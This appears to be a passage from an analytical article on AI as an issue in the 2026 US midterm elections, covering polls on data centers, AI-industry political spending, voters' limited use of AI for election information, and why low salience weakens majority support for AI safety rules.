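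By the autumn, candidates had little to gain from defending data centers. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, asked registered voters how they felt about elected officials who support building data centers in their area:

| Voters | Dislike such officials | Like such officials |
|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | 61% | 8% |
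| Democratic | 75% | Not given |
| Republican | 44% | 14% |

Republicans were less hostile, and about 4 in 10 of them neither liked nor disliked such officials. Eriech Tapia, a 30-year-old Republican in Virginia, said that data centers help keep the country competitive but that he worries about how much electricity they use (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

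In northeastern Pennsylvania, the Democrat Paige Cognetti used the issue of data centers against Rob Bresnahan, a Republican House member endorsed by Trump, in one of the state's most competitive districts. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes a Cognetti ad that compared data centers with earlier industries, which had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up". The region has a long history of coal mining, so most voters probably understood the comparison.

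The result of a race like that is weak evidence about voters' views on data centers, whichever candidate won. Cognetti ran in a good year for Democrats, in a place where prices were already the main concern. Candidates of either party could also take the popular position on data centers. When both candidates promise to protect people's electricity bills, the issue may change local policy a lot without affecting who wins.

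People and companies with a financial interest in AI law had also prepared for the election. Leading the Future, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favors light national rules over separate state laws. On the other side, in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

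Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. An affiliated group's ads criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company that sells to ICE, the federal immigration agency. The dispute was about AI law, but the ads' funders apparently expected immigration to sway more Democratic voters. That fits the polls on which issues matter most to voters. It also shows how industry money can affect AI policy in a race where voters hear very little about AI.

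### Using AI to learn about the election

AP-NORC also asked whether people had used AI for information about the election or planned to. Labow reports that few had:

- 21% for learning about a candidate or an issue on the ballot
- 12% for finding out how to vote
- 10% for finding out how to register
- 10% for deciding whom to vote for

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 21% is more than 55 million people and 10% is about 27 million. The figures include both people who had already used AI and people who only planned to, some of whom surely never did. But they may also miss people who don't think of reading the AI-written summary above their search results as "using AI".

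Most people who use AI apparently don't use it to learn about candidates or ballot issues. AP-NORC found in July 2025 that 60% of adults used AI to search for information, almost three times the share who had used it or meant to use it for this purpose. Lack of trust is one likely reason. In a June poll for The Center Square, a news service, 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased political information, according to Power 107's *Most Americans don’t trust AI for news*. Results were similar across the parties. People may also not need much help, since voters who choose by party can decide without looking anything up.

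AI mistakes about voting procedure could do more immediate damage than AI's influence on the 10% who might let it help them choose a candidate. Someone who gets the wrong registration deadline may not be able to vote at all, while a voter who gets a one-sided summary of a candidate can still hear the other side. The poll doesn't show how often AI gave people wrong answers, or whether they checked them.

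### Why a majority can have little effect on policy

Members of Congress who want to be reelected have to think about how many people would change their vote over a bill, which can be very different from how many support it. Suppose 80% of voters favor an AI safety bill and 10% oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would vote on that issue alone, a member who backs the bill gains 0.8% of the electorate and loses 1%, even though supporters outnumber opponents eight to one.

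Gun control is the standard American example. In April 2013, when polls showed that about nine in ten Americans favored background checks for gun buyers, a bill to expand them got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to treat it as a deciding issue. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with 39 state policies. They found that policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time and followed opinion more closely on issues that got more public attention.

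Low salience also gives organized groups more influence. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake will usually organize more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. A company that could lose billions of dollars under a new rule will hire lobbyists, while a person who is vaguely uneasy about AI won't. AI is a slightly unusual case because some of the companies that would be regulated have asked for regulation. Disagreement among these companies may leave Congress more room to act than a united industry would.

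Congressional staffers seem to have judged quite well how little AI would matter in the midterms. Only 6% of those in Punchbowl's April survey put AI or data centers among voters' top three issues, and Democrats (7%) and Republicans (5%) barely differed. That is close to the 4% of voters in Puck's poll who chose AI as one of their top two issues.

Voters who care about AI have trouble rewarding anyone for acting on it. More than half of adults prefer neither party on the subject, and neither party offered a settled position. Even if Congress passed a bill to slow AI development, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats' gains in November therefore don't make a federal slowdown law likely while he is president, unless he changes his mind.

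However, politicians pay some attention to opinions that voters aren't currently acting on. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators also try to anticipate what voters would think if an opponent or a disaster drew attention to a legislator's vote. The importance voters give an issue can change quickly. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Hardly anyone named terrorism in the summer of 2001, but 46% did in October.

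The AI break-ins of summer 2026 did little damage that ordinary people could see, and AI stayed near the bottom of voters' lists of concerns. An incident that shut down hospitals or emptied bank accounts would make AI matter more to voters. Since 86% of adults favor independent safety standards, a member of Congress who had voted against them would then struggle to explain that vote.
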